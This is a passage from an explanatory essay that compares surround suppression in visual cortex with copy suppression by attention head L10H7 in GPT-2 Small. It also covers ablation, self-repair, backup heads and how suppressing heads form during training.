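The equations for an inhibition-stabilized network show how a surround could excite interneurons and still reduce the inhibition a cell receives. In the earlier example, extra drive to the inhibitory cells lowered excitatory activity from 8 to 6 and inhibitory activity from 9 to 8. Both connections onto the excitatory cells have a weight of 2, so the excitation these cells receive from the network falls from 16 to 12 and the inhibition from 18 to 16. A researcher recording from one of these cells would see both inputs fall, as Ozeki and colleagues did.

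That example has fixed weights, so it can't explain why suppression is weaker for faint stimuli. The stabilized supralinear network, which Rubin and colleagues applied to surround suppression in 2015, adds this dependence. Each unit's steady firing rate is a power of its net input:

$$r = K\left[I_{ext} + I_{exc} - I_{inh}\right]_+^{\,n}$$

$I_{ext}$ comes from outside the network, $I_{exc}$ and $I_{inh}$ come from other units, and the bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Since $n$ is greater than 1, each additional unit of input raises the rate more than the one before. With $K = 0.01$ and $n = 2$, a small increase in input raises the rate by 0.2 per unit when the net input is 10 and by 2 per unit when it is 100.

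Now suppose a group of excitatory cells excites itself with a total weight of 1. At a net input of 10, a small increase in activity returns only 0.2 times as large and dies away. At a net input of 100, it returns twice as large and would keep growing without inhibition. The same wiring can therefore pass on a faint stimulus nearly unchanged but depend on inhibition to stay stable when the stimulus is strong.

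Obeid and Miller (2025), in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, built a two-dimensional version of the network with 5,625 excitatory and 5,625 inhibitory units, representing an 8-millimetre-wide patch of V1. For a large, high-contrast grating, the average suppression index was 0.79 for excitatory units and 0.27 for inhibitory ones. Excitation and inhibition both fell in this model and in a version with more realistic spiking cells.

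This result required nearby cells to be connected so strongly that the local circuit needed inhibition to stay stable. Excitatory connections onto inhibitory cells also had to become stronger with distance, relative to those onto excitatory cells. As a grating grows, an inhibitory cell gains excitation from distant cells but loses it from suppressed neighbours, and its activity falls only if the loss is larger. Nobody has measured whether synaptic strength changes with distance in this way, so the second condition is a prediction. Obeid and Miller also found that in the earlier two-dimensional model by Rubin and colleagues, the inhibition that cells received had risen. The supralinear rule can therefore produce surround suppression with either more or less inhibition.

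The model may also help reconcile the two cat studies. Excitatory units responded best to gratings 1.14 degrees wide on average, and inhibitory units to gratings 1.75 degrees wide. Between these sizes, inhibitory firing is generally still rising while excitatory firing has started to fall. A moderate surround might therefore increase inhibition and a larger one reduce it. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments differed in more than size.

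### Release when centre and surround differ

The surround suppresses a cell much less when the stripes in the surround are at right angles to those in the centre. Keller, Dipoppa and colleagues (2020), in *A Disinhibitory Circuit for Contextual Modulation in Primary Visual Cortex*, traced part of this reduction to VIP cells, which inhibit SOM cells. Using optical recordings in mice, they found that VIP cells are inactive when centre and surround are similar, so SOM cells can suppress excitatory cells. When centre and surround differ, VIP cells become active and inhibit the SOM cells, which then suppress the excitatory cells less.

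Their model predicted that silencing VIP cells would make responses depend less on context, and an experiment confirmed this. In this circuit, only VIP cells switch off the SOM cells when centre and surround differ.

Keller and colleagues also found that context changes the activity of SOM cells in the opposite direction from all the other V1 cells they studied. So during suppression, inhibition from SOM cells can rise while other interneurons become less active, and the total inhibition a cell receives may fall. This would reconcile Adesnik's result with Ozeki's, if cats and mice have similar circuits.

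However, the local circuit may not be the main source of surround suppression. Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues reanalysed mouse data and found that larger stimuli only weakly increase the area of V1 that responds, which conflicts with earlier models. In their model, cells in layers 2 and 3 inherit most of their suppression from another layer. Suppression might also begin in the thalamus or depend on feedback from higher visual areas.

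### The case for a parallel

A surround suppresses a cell's response most when its orientation matches the centre's, and L10H7 lowers "love" when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. In both cases the context mainly modifies a signal that is already there. A surround alone rarely pushes a cell's firing below its spontaneous rate, and L10H7 has very little effect when it attends to earlier words that the model isn't predicting.

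Suppression can also grow with the strength of the signal in both systems. L10H7 subtracts more from words that the language model predicts more strongly. In an example from Obeid and Miller's model, a surround of fixed contrast slightly strengthens the response to a faint centre but suppresses the response to a stronger one. L10H7 does not strengthen weak predictions and only subtracts less from them.

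Perhaps the closest resemblance comes from an experiment with two signals at once. In 2015, Trott and Born laid two gratings with different orientations over each other in the centre. They described the response $R$ of a population of cells as a weighted sum of its responses to each grating alone:

$$R = w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the responses to each centre grating shown separately, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights in the response to both gratings together. When a surround grating had the same orientation as the second centre grating, $w_2$ fell more than $w_1$. Obeid and Miller's model shows the same effect because its long-range connections link cells with similar preferred orientations. L10H7 is similarly selective. If a model assigns high probability to both "love" and "war" as the next word and the text already contains "love", L10H7 suppresses "love" more than "war".

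Researchers often explain surround suppression as a way to discount redundant information. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so expected events carry little. Neighbouring parts of a natural image often have similar orientations, because edges and textures extend across them. Suppose that vertical stripes in the surround make vertical stripes in the centre 80% likely, and that horizontal stripes in the surround make them 10% likely. Vertical stripes in the centre then carry 0.3 bits in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. A cell that responds less in the first case fires fewer spikes for what its neighbours have already signalled, and makes corners and borders stand out.

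Copy suppression seems to fit this description. The earlier "love" is already available to every later position, so a second "love" might appear redundant in the same way.

### Likely matches and overpredicted repeats

The redundancy argument depends on different statistics in the two cases. A visual cell loses little by responding weakly to a matching centre because matches are common. L10H7 reduces the model's loss when repeats are less common than the earlier layers predict. In the invented example where those layers give "love" a probability of 57%, the head helps on average only if "love" comes next less than about 38% of the time. If repeated words were as likely as the matching stripes, at 80%, the head would increase the loss.

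Copy suppression may also discount redundancy between components of the model that copy the same word, rather than between the two occurrences of the word. Suppose three heads each attend to the same earlier "love" and each add 1 to its logit. Together they add 3, although they all rely on a single piece of evidence. If that evidence justifies an increase of only 1.4, a later head can improve the prediction by subtracting 1.6. This account is a conjecture, but it is compatible with the finding that L10H7 lowers the logits of words that other heads have copied.

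### Neighbours, predictions and lost excitation

Surround suppression depends on distance, because it comes from a region a few times wider than the receptive field. Cavanaugh and colleagues found that, within that region, small patches of stripes suppressed most when the stripes pointed towards the receptive field. McDougall and colleagues describe no comparable rule about distance for L10H7. GPT-2's heads receive information about position, so distance could still affect the head's attention, but a match doesn't require the two words to be neighbours.

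GPT-2 also can't attend to later tokens, so a token's context is only the text before it, whereas a surround grating usually appears at the same time as the centre and on every side of it.

A more basic difference is that the centre in surround suppression is a stimulus present when the cell responds, whereas its counterpart in copy suppression is a predicted word. In "All's fair in love and", the current word is "and", and L10H7 acts on the prediction that "love" comes next. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted word with the current word in their weight analysis, the match with earlier words was much weaker. Two matching gratings are therefore a poor analogy for this case, because "love" has occurred only once when L10H7 acts, and the prediction that it will occur again may be wrong.

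The mechanisms also reduce the signal differently. In the stabilized supralinear network, cells near the recorded one fire less and so excite it less. This explains why the most suppressive surround can follow the centre's orientation. If the centre stripes tilt away from a cell's preference, much of the cell's excitation comes from neighbours that prefer the tilted stripes, and a surround with the same tilt suppresses those neighbours most. Obeid and Miller's model reproduces this only in part, because its most suppressive surround rotates about half as far as the centre, while in recordings it rotates nearly as far.

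L10H7 doesn't remove support for "love" in this way, because the copying heads' output stays in the residual stream. If L10H7 worked like Ozeki and colleagues' cells, the score for "love" would fall because the copying heads wrote less, even though L10H7 also subtracted less. An ordinary transformer can't do this within a single prediction.

Whether the two effects share an equation depends on what counts as the response. In the invented example, L10H7 subtracts 1.6 from the logit of "love", which multiplies the word's term in the softmax, $e^z$, by $e^{-1.6}$, or about 0.20. Subtraction from a logit is therefore division on this scale, which seems to fit the macaque data. However, when the earlier layers predict "love" only weakly and the head subtracts 0.2, the factor is 0.82, so L10H7's factor depends on the prediction that it lowers. In the model that fitted Cavanaugh and colleagues'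 cells best on average, the factor depends on the contrast of the surround but not on the strength of the centre.

### Subtracting a prediction or subtracting from one

Predictive coding is a theory in which the brain predicts its own inputs and passes on mainly the errors. It might seem to join the two kinds of suppression, since it explains surround suppression by prediction, and language models are trained to predict. In the influential version that Rao and Ballard published in 1999, a higher visual area sends predictions to a lower one, and the lower area returns the part of its activity that they failed to predict. In simplified form,

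$$e = x - Wr, \qquad \Delta r = \eta\, W^T e$$

Here $x$ is the activity in the lower area, $r$ is the higher area's estimate of what is in the image, and $Wr$ is the activity that this estimate predicts. The error $e$ adjusts the estimate in small steps of size $\eta$.

Suppose the stripes in the centre give an input of 10. If matching stripes surround them, the higher area predicts an input of 7, leaving an error of 3. If the surrounding stripes are at right angles to them, it predicts only 1 and the error is 9. A cell that signals the error therefore responds less when centre and surround match. After Rao and Ballard trained their network on natural images, which contain many long contours, its error cells responded less to long bars than to short ones. When they removed feedback from the higher level, the cells kept responding to the long bars.

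Surround suppression alone is not good evidence for predictive coding, because Obeid and Miller's network produces it without any units assigned to carry predictions or errors. They note that researchers have linked surround suppression both to predictive coding and to Bayesian inference about the causes of an image, and they leave open which of these computations, if any, the circuit performs.

Predictive coding subtracts a prediction from an input and leaves an error, whereas L10H7 subtracts from a prediction and leaves another prediction. In the example, L10H7 lowers the value for "love" from 5 to 3.4, which is a more cautious estimate of what comes next. The 3.4 can't be an error in Rao and Ballard's sense, because the next word hasn't yet arrived to be compared with the prediction.

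A head that did predictive coding would have to act one position later. After "war" appeared, the head could attend back to "and", where the model predicted the next word, and subtract that prediction from the representation of "war". Its output would be small when the prediction was good and would grow with the error.

Language models do have an error signal of this kind, but only during training. The loss changes with the logit of token $v$ at the rate

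$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. If the model gives "love" 57% and "war" 35%, and "war" comes next, the errors are 0.57 for "love" and −0.65 for "war". Training uses these numbers to adjust the weights, including those of L10H7. The head doesn't calculate them when the model reads or writes text.

### Changing the source of a prediction

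To imitate the growing grating, researchers could repeat "love" more often in the earlier text, hold its logit just before L10H7 constant and measure how much the head subtracts. The subtraction would probably grow and then level off, as surround suppression does, but the softmax in the head's attention would be enough to produce this curve. If one earlier "love" receives half of the attention and each copy gets the same raw score, two copies together receive 67%, four receive 80% and eight receive 89%.

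A more informative test would vary the source of the prediction while keeping its strength constant. If the head discounts what the context has already supplied, it should subtract more from a prediction that other heads copied from the text than from an equally strong prediction from another source. This would correspond to surround suppression that mainly reduces the part of a cell's input matching the surround.

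Researchers could run GPT-2 Small twice on "All's fair in love and". In the second run, they would stop the heads before layer 10 from attending from "and" to "love", which should remove most of the copied prediction of "love". They would then add the unembedding vector of "love" to the residual stream just before layer 10 until the word's logit matched its value in the first run. L10H7 would have the same text to attend to and an equally strong prediction in both runs.

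If the head subtracted about 1.6 each time, it would be responding to the prediction regardless of its source, which would be evidence against the redundancy account. A much smaller subtraction in the second run would support that account, although the head might also respond less because the added vector lacks some other feature of a natural prediction.

McDougall and colleagues came close to this test in the name task. They found that L10H7 responds to something in the name movers' outputs besides the predicted name, but they did not compare copied and added predictions of equal strength. Nobody appears to have published that comparison since.

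## What happens when the suppressing parts are removed

Removing L10H7 from GPT-2 Small makes the model's predictions only slightly worse on average. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText and plotted the losses on a scale from 3.03 to 3.044, so the loss can't have risen by much more than 0.014. A rise of 0.014 would mean the model typically gives the actual next token about 1.4% less probability. (A footnote in the same paper lists the head's direct effect as above 0.05, which doesn't fit that scale.) The average change is small partly because the head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves.

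The effect of removal on the model's confidence is less clear. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with how often it is right, and found that L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. Removing the head should therefore make the model more overconfident, but they also write that removing its direct effect makes the model underconfident.

### A second head subtracts more

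L11H10 also performs copy suppression, one layer after L10H7, so the amount it subtracts depends on how much L10H7 has already subtracted. Suppose the logit of "love" is 5 and L10H7 lowers it to 3.4. L11H10 then receives a weaker prediction and subtracts only 0.3, which leaves 3.1. Without L10H7, L11H10 receives the full prediction and subtracts, say, 1.2, which leaves 3.8. Removing L10H7, which subtracted 1.6, therefore raises the final logit by only 0.7.

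McDougall and colleagues looked for this effect by keeping L10H7's direct contribution and ablating only its influence on later components. They expected both heads to subtract in full, which in the example would push "love" down to 2.2. The loss rose about twice as much as it did when they left L10H7's connection to L11H10 intact, so this connection accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. To their surprise, the connection made little difference to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

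### Repair by having less to suppress

L11H10's response is an example of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour and partly offset a removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

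Suppressing heads can also partly make up for the loss of the heads they oppose. In the sentence about Mary and John, suppose the name movers add 3 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", the two negative heads subtract 1.2, and everything else adds 1.7, for a lead of 3.5. If a researcher removes the name movers and nothing else changes, the lead falls to 0.5. But the model now predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to her name less and subtract only 0.3, which raises the lead by 0.9. If other later components add another 1.4, the final lead is 2.8.

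To find out how much of the repair in GPT-2 Small came from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured each later component's contribution to the lead before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of the repair due to component $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C}(y_i - x_i)}$$

where $C$ is the set of components that come after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%, as they do in the invented example (0.9 out of 2.3). The denominator is a net total, so components that make the damage worse reduce it.

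McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the negative heads lost almost all their preference for "Mary" when the name movers stopped supplying that prediction. Both heads work as they always do, but on a weaker prediction, so neither has to detect any damage.

### Backup heads

Most of the remaining repair in the name task comes from a different kind of head, which contributes little to the answer in the intact model but copies "Mary" once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found several of these heads and called them backup name movers. Other researchers call them backup heads.

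When the name movers copy "Mary", negative heads attend to the name more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes negative heads subtract less from the logit and backup heads attend to "Mary" more. Backup heads copy what they attend to, so both changes raise the logit.

McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights by combining each name mover's OV circuit with each later head's QK circuit for 141 names. However, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" doesn't seem to be what suppresses the backup heads. Removing the unembedding direction of "Mary" from the name movers' output barely changed most backup heads' contributions, so some other part of that output must control them.

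Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small and ranks the other 141 heads by how much their importance grows. This method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by single removals from the intact model does so only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

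The term "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that some of these heads move names in ordinary text even when no heads have been removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove that signal before the backup heads can act on it.

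### Self-repair in other tasks and models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete plays, and removed one layer's attention output at a time by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts. In their main example, removing attention in layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

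Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the model's leading prediction, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer promoting it was removed. For removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers suppressing less, and a linear fit between the removed effect and the response explained 92% of the variance.

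Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and tested them on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the components after them made up for part of the loss. This self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. They concluded that it is unlikely to have one simple mechanism.

The final layer normalization contributed to the repair. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining logits. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3. This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

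Another source of the repair was a small number of neurons that normally subtract part of what the removed head writes. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of one late head, L30H8, in more than 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may be related to the suppression neurons Gurnee and colleagues found, which would explain why different groups of words involve different neurons.

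### Less suppression to release in larger models

The 39% figure comes from one small model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same name task to measure how the sources of repair change with model size. They write the harm to the final answer as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the change due to the final normalization.

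In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, copy-suppressing heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by 0.41. Removing the ten heads that contribute most to that lead reduced this suppression by 0.32. That reduction supplied about a third of the total repair of 0.97, similar to the 39% in GPT-2 Small. The other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51.

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison, because they share the same training data. Gupta and colleagues estimated the repair at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the lead:

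| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | About 1.1, or 25% of the lead | 0.2, or 5% of the lead |
| Share of the 0.5 offset by releasing it | About 73% | Just over 10% |
| Total repair | About 0.55 | About 0.12 |

The smaller model overcorrected slightly and ended with a larger lead than before the damage. The larger one had little suppression to release, and its other components also responded weakly. Copy suppression seems to contribute much less to self-repair in the largest Pythia model than in GPT-2 Small. Self-repair as a whole doesn't necessarily fade with size, however, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored most of its losses on factual questions.

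### Does removal switch anything on?

Removing a component compares only two states, present and absent, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the damage gradually. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the signal for whether a statement is true. They changed that signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the model's verdict. For most components, the contribution followed a straight line:

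$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal points to the opposite verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its $\gamma_r$ is negative. It pushes against the signal in the intact model and pushes less as the signal weakens.

The same line can describe both negative heads and backup heads. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 after the removal, as a negative head might. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is still −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the removal, so it looks like a backup head that has just switched on, even though its response to the signal hasn't changed.

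Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. This is a strong claim, given that they chose the 81 components for having output weights linked to words about truth or falsity, and that the line holds only within the range of naturally occurring signals.

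Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that opposition is already present in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they report that a layer cancels more of the previous layer's output when that output is stronger. But this pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair there.

### Pruning heads and neurons

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed parts of GPT-2 Small much less selectively. They made twelve versions without retraining, each by deleting 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, chosen by weight size or at random. They report that the suppressive role of the negative name movers was "decoupled or inverted" in all twelve.

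The evidence is a score that compares each group of heads before and after pruning. The score for the negative name movers was always negative, between −0.205 and −0.539. But it was still between −0.300 and −0.467 in the three versions where pruning had deleted these heads and they contributed nothing. A negative score may therefore reflect only the loss of the heads' negative effect, so it doesn't show that they have begun to raise the name they used to lower.

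The negative heads' direct contributions are more informative. They reversed sign in eight versions, to at most 23% of their original size, and were close to zero in a ninth. In all eight, the name movers' contribution also reversed, which fits the earlier conjecture that the negative heads lower "John" once the damaged name movers copy it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest instead that negative heads are fragile because they have to target the repeated name precisely, but in the intact model these heads lower the other name.

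### When inhibition fails in the cortex

Blocking inhibition in the cortex can be far more disruptive than removing L10H7. Drugs that block GABA transmission cause seizures. In 1989, Chagnac-Amitai and Connors treated slices of rat cortex with low doses of bicuculline, which blocks a common type of GABA receptor. Reducing inhibition by about 10% to 20% was enough for synchronized activity to spread sideways through the tissue.

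Silencing one class of interneuron, as Atallah and colleagues and Phillips and Hasenstaub did, leaves the other interneurons working and usually has milder effects.

The earlier two-equation model of an inhibition-stabilized network shows why the size of the block matters. Let $a$ be the strength of inhibition onto the excitatory cells, which was 2 in the original example. With the same outside inputs of 10 and 2, excitatory activity settles at

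$$E = \frac{10 - a}{a - 1}$$

This gives 8 in the intact network. Blocking 20% of the inhibition ($a = 1.6$) raises it to 14, and blocking 40% raises it to 44. At 50%, it can't settle at any level, because the excitatory cells keep exciting each other and the remaining inhibition can't grow fast enough to stop them.

If the excitatory cells excited themselves with a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, even blocking inhibition completely would only raise their activity from 3.2 to 20. The runaway growth comes from this self-excitation, which inhibition normally limits.

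A transformer has no feedback loop within a single prediction, so removing a component can change only what comes after it, as McGrath and colleagues point out. After L10H7, GPT-2 Small has only two feed-forward layers and the 12 heads of layer 11 left to run. Removing L10H7 can't make the name movers write "Mary" more strongly.

### Estimating what a part normally does

Removing a part can change the output by less or more than the part normally contributes. In the example with L10H7 and L11H10, removing a head that subtracted 1.6 raised the final logit by only 0.7. In the cortical model, the excitatory cells normally receive 18 units of inhibition, so blocking 20% of it takes away 3.6 units at first. That alone would raise their activity from 8 to 11.6, but it rises to 14 because the excitatory cells then excite each other more.

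The inhibition these cells receive also ends up higher than before the block, at 24 units instead of 18, because the more active excitatory cells drive the interneurons harder. A researcher who measured only the final level might conclude that the drug had strengthened inhibition.

In a language model, researchers can measure both the direct effect of removing a component, with every later component held fixed, and the total change once those later components respond. Rushing and Nanda also recommend not replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream most. They recommend holding the normalization fixed or ablating only selected paths. Partial repair does limited harm when researchers only want to find the most important heads, because a few heads matter much more than the rest. It is a bigger problem for borderline heads and for backups that seem unimportant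 until another head is removed.

Researchers cannot hold the rest of a living cortex fixed in this way. They can come closest by silencing interneurons with a brief pulse of light and measuring the earliest change in their targets, before the rest of the circuit responds.

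## When suppression forms, and why

Removing L10H7 barely raises GPT-2 Small's average loss, so it isn't obvious why training would produce such a head. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative. The head might reduce the model's overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier heads, or cancel a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. They also warn that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. For example, L10H7 suppresses "prison" when it attends to "prisons", but it may have learned this only after it began suppressing exact repeats.

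### The cost of a confident mistake

The overconfidence theory depends on the logarithm in the loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model raises the probability of "love" from 90% to 99%. If "love" comes next, the loss falls by only 0.10. If another word comes next, the loss rises by 2.30, because every other word now has a tenth of its earlier probability. The extra confidence reduces the average loss only if "love" comes next more than 96% of the time.

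Training corrects overconfidence at less extreme probabilities too. Averaged over many similar texts, the error signal for a word's logit is the probability the model gives the word minus the fraction of those texts in which the word comes next. If the model is overconfident about the word, this difference is positive, so training tends to lower the logit.

A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives an 80% probability come next 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. McDougall and colleagues scored GPT-2 Small's overconfidence on a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means complete certainty about every prediction. In their chart, L10H7 reduces this score, but they write that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would mean the head increases the score.

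A separate measurement supports the chart. Most heads lower the entropy of the model's predictions, but L10H7 raises it. L11H10 has a similar but smaller effect, as does L8H10, one of Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads. Removing L10H7 should therefore make the predictions more certain, and the model more overconfident unless its accuracy also improved.

Even if the chart is right, the drop in overconfidence could be a by-product of some other function, as McDougall and colleagues point out. L10H7 lowers predictions of words already in the text, so it can't help with a confident wrong guess at a new word. Training could also reduce overconfident copying by weakening the copying heads. But a separate suppression head has the advantage that it can subtract a lot from strong predictions and leave weak ones nearly unchanged.

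### Crude copying and shared embeddings

The naive-copying theory assumes that most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. An article that mentions cocaine, for example, will probably mention it again. Early heads might learn the crude rule of raising the logits of words already in the text, and negative heads might then form to correct the cases where this rule fails. In their blog post *All's fair in love and love*, McDougall and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" when they remove the negative head L10H7. This illustrates the theory well, but it only shows what the head does in the trained model, so it doesn't explain why the head formed.

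The shared-embedding theory applies to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In these models, the current token's vector slightly raises that token's own logit, by an amount proportional to the vector's squared length. A negative head could cancel this bias, but that wouldn't explain why L10H7 lowers "love" in "All's fair in love and", where the current word is "and". Shared embeddings also can't be necessary for copy suppression, since Pythia lacks them and still shows weaker signs of it. They might explain, though, why the strongest negative heads turned up in GPT-2 Small and in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained.

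The function words that L10H7 often fails to suppress, such as "of" and "the", don't help to choose between the theories. Their unembedding vectors tend to be shorter than average in GPT-2 Small. Shorter vectors might lead to less confident predictions, which would leave less overconfidence to correct. They also reduce the side effect of shared embeddings, since a vector with 80% of the average length contributes only 64% as much to its own logit. One appearance of "the" is also weak evidence that it will appear again, so copying it in early heads wouldn't improve predictions.

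McDougall and colleagues propose testing the theories on checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. If negative heads form to reduce overconfidence, a new negative head should help most where the model is nearly certain of a wrong word. If these heads correct naive copying, they should form around the time other heads begin to copy. If they cancel the side effect of shared embeddings, a new one should attend mainly to the current token.

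### When Pythia prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin used Pythia checkpoints to study how suppression develops on the name task. Unlike the negative name movers, the suppressing heads they followed lower "John", the wrong answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about how L10H7 forms.

They measured how often the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", which a model guessing at random would do half the time. The 160-million-parameter Pythia started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later came close to 100%. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters fell to 29.3% and 36.3%. Over the same period, the smallest model got better at predicting text in general. Its average loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

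At its low point, the smallest model's top prediction was a token other than "John" or "Mary" on 98.7% of the prompts. It had a weak but consistent preference for the wrong name, giving "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%.

The preference also appears in other training runs and in sentences that don't follow a rigid template. In nine more models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, accuracy fell to 27.7% on average. On a more varied set of 34 sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand, the original 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only once at its low point.

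The second "John" shows that the name is repeated, which helps a trained model rule it out. Early in training, this information has the opposite effect. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length, the average lead of "Mary" rose from −0.75 to +0.17 at the low point. In the fully trained model, the same change lowered the lead from +3.79 to −0.34.

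### Copying heads and a late suppressor

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the early mistake to attention heads that copy the repeated name. They first looked for heads that helped the model choose the right name when replaced, and found 21 of 144 in the smallest model. On new prompts, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. In a separate comparison in the smallest model, none of 200 sets of similar heads changed the lead by more than 0.06.

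To check that the heads were copying a particular name, the researchers replaced only what these heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had another name there. In the smallest model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The researchers also found no extra boost from the model detecting that two mentions of a name match, since two mentions together raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects.

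Next, they found the head in each fully trained model whose replacement most reduced the lead of "Mary", and followed that head back through training. In the smallest model this was L8H9:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

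When accuracy was lowest, the head was almost inactive on this task. By the next checkpoint, 1,000 steps later, the head was active and accuracy was recovering. There are no checkpoints in between, so it is unclear whether the head changed suddenly or gradually.

Copying the fully trained weights of this one head into the early model raised the lead of "Mary" from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the improvement the model would eventually make. The corresponding head recovered 41% in the largest model and 68% in the 410-million-parameter model. As a control, the researchers copied the trained weights of eight randomly chosen heads, which recovered at most 11% and slightly lowered the lead in the smallest model.

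Training changed where the head attends and what it writes, as well as how strongly it acts. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16, accuracy rose only to 36%.

L8H9 also seems to work differently from L10H7. A copy suppression head attends to whichever word the model is predicting. The finished model nearly always rates "Mary" as more likely than "John", but L8H9 attends mostly to "John". This would still be consistent with copy suppression if the layers before it favoured "John", but Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether they do.

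### Which theory the timing supports

The timing best fits the naive-copying theory, because the copying heads were already pushing the model towards the wrong name when the suppressing head was nearly inactive. In a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints, a group of copying heads was reliably harmful from step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only from step 6,000.

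The overconfidence theory also requires copying to come first, because a model can't be overconfident about a word it doesn't yet predict. The theory says negative heads form because near-certain predictions gain little and risk a lot, but the smallest model gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4% shortly before its suppressing head became active. This is only moderate evidence against the theory, because the model may have been much more confident about copied words in other texts.

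Shared embeddings can't account for the order in Pythia, which doesn't have them. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two of the Stanford GPT-2 models, which do. At step 1,500, information about the repetition was already harmful, but replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect.

A more direct test would track the negative name movers, the heads that lower "Mary", through the training of those GPT-2 models. If they became active only after the name movers had begun to copy, the naive-copying theory would have much stronger support for the kind of head it was meant to explain.

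### Why copying might come first

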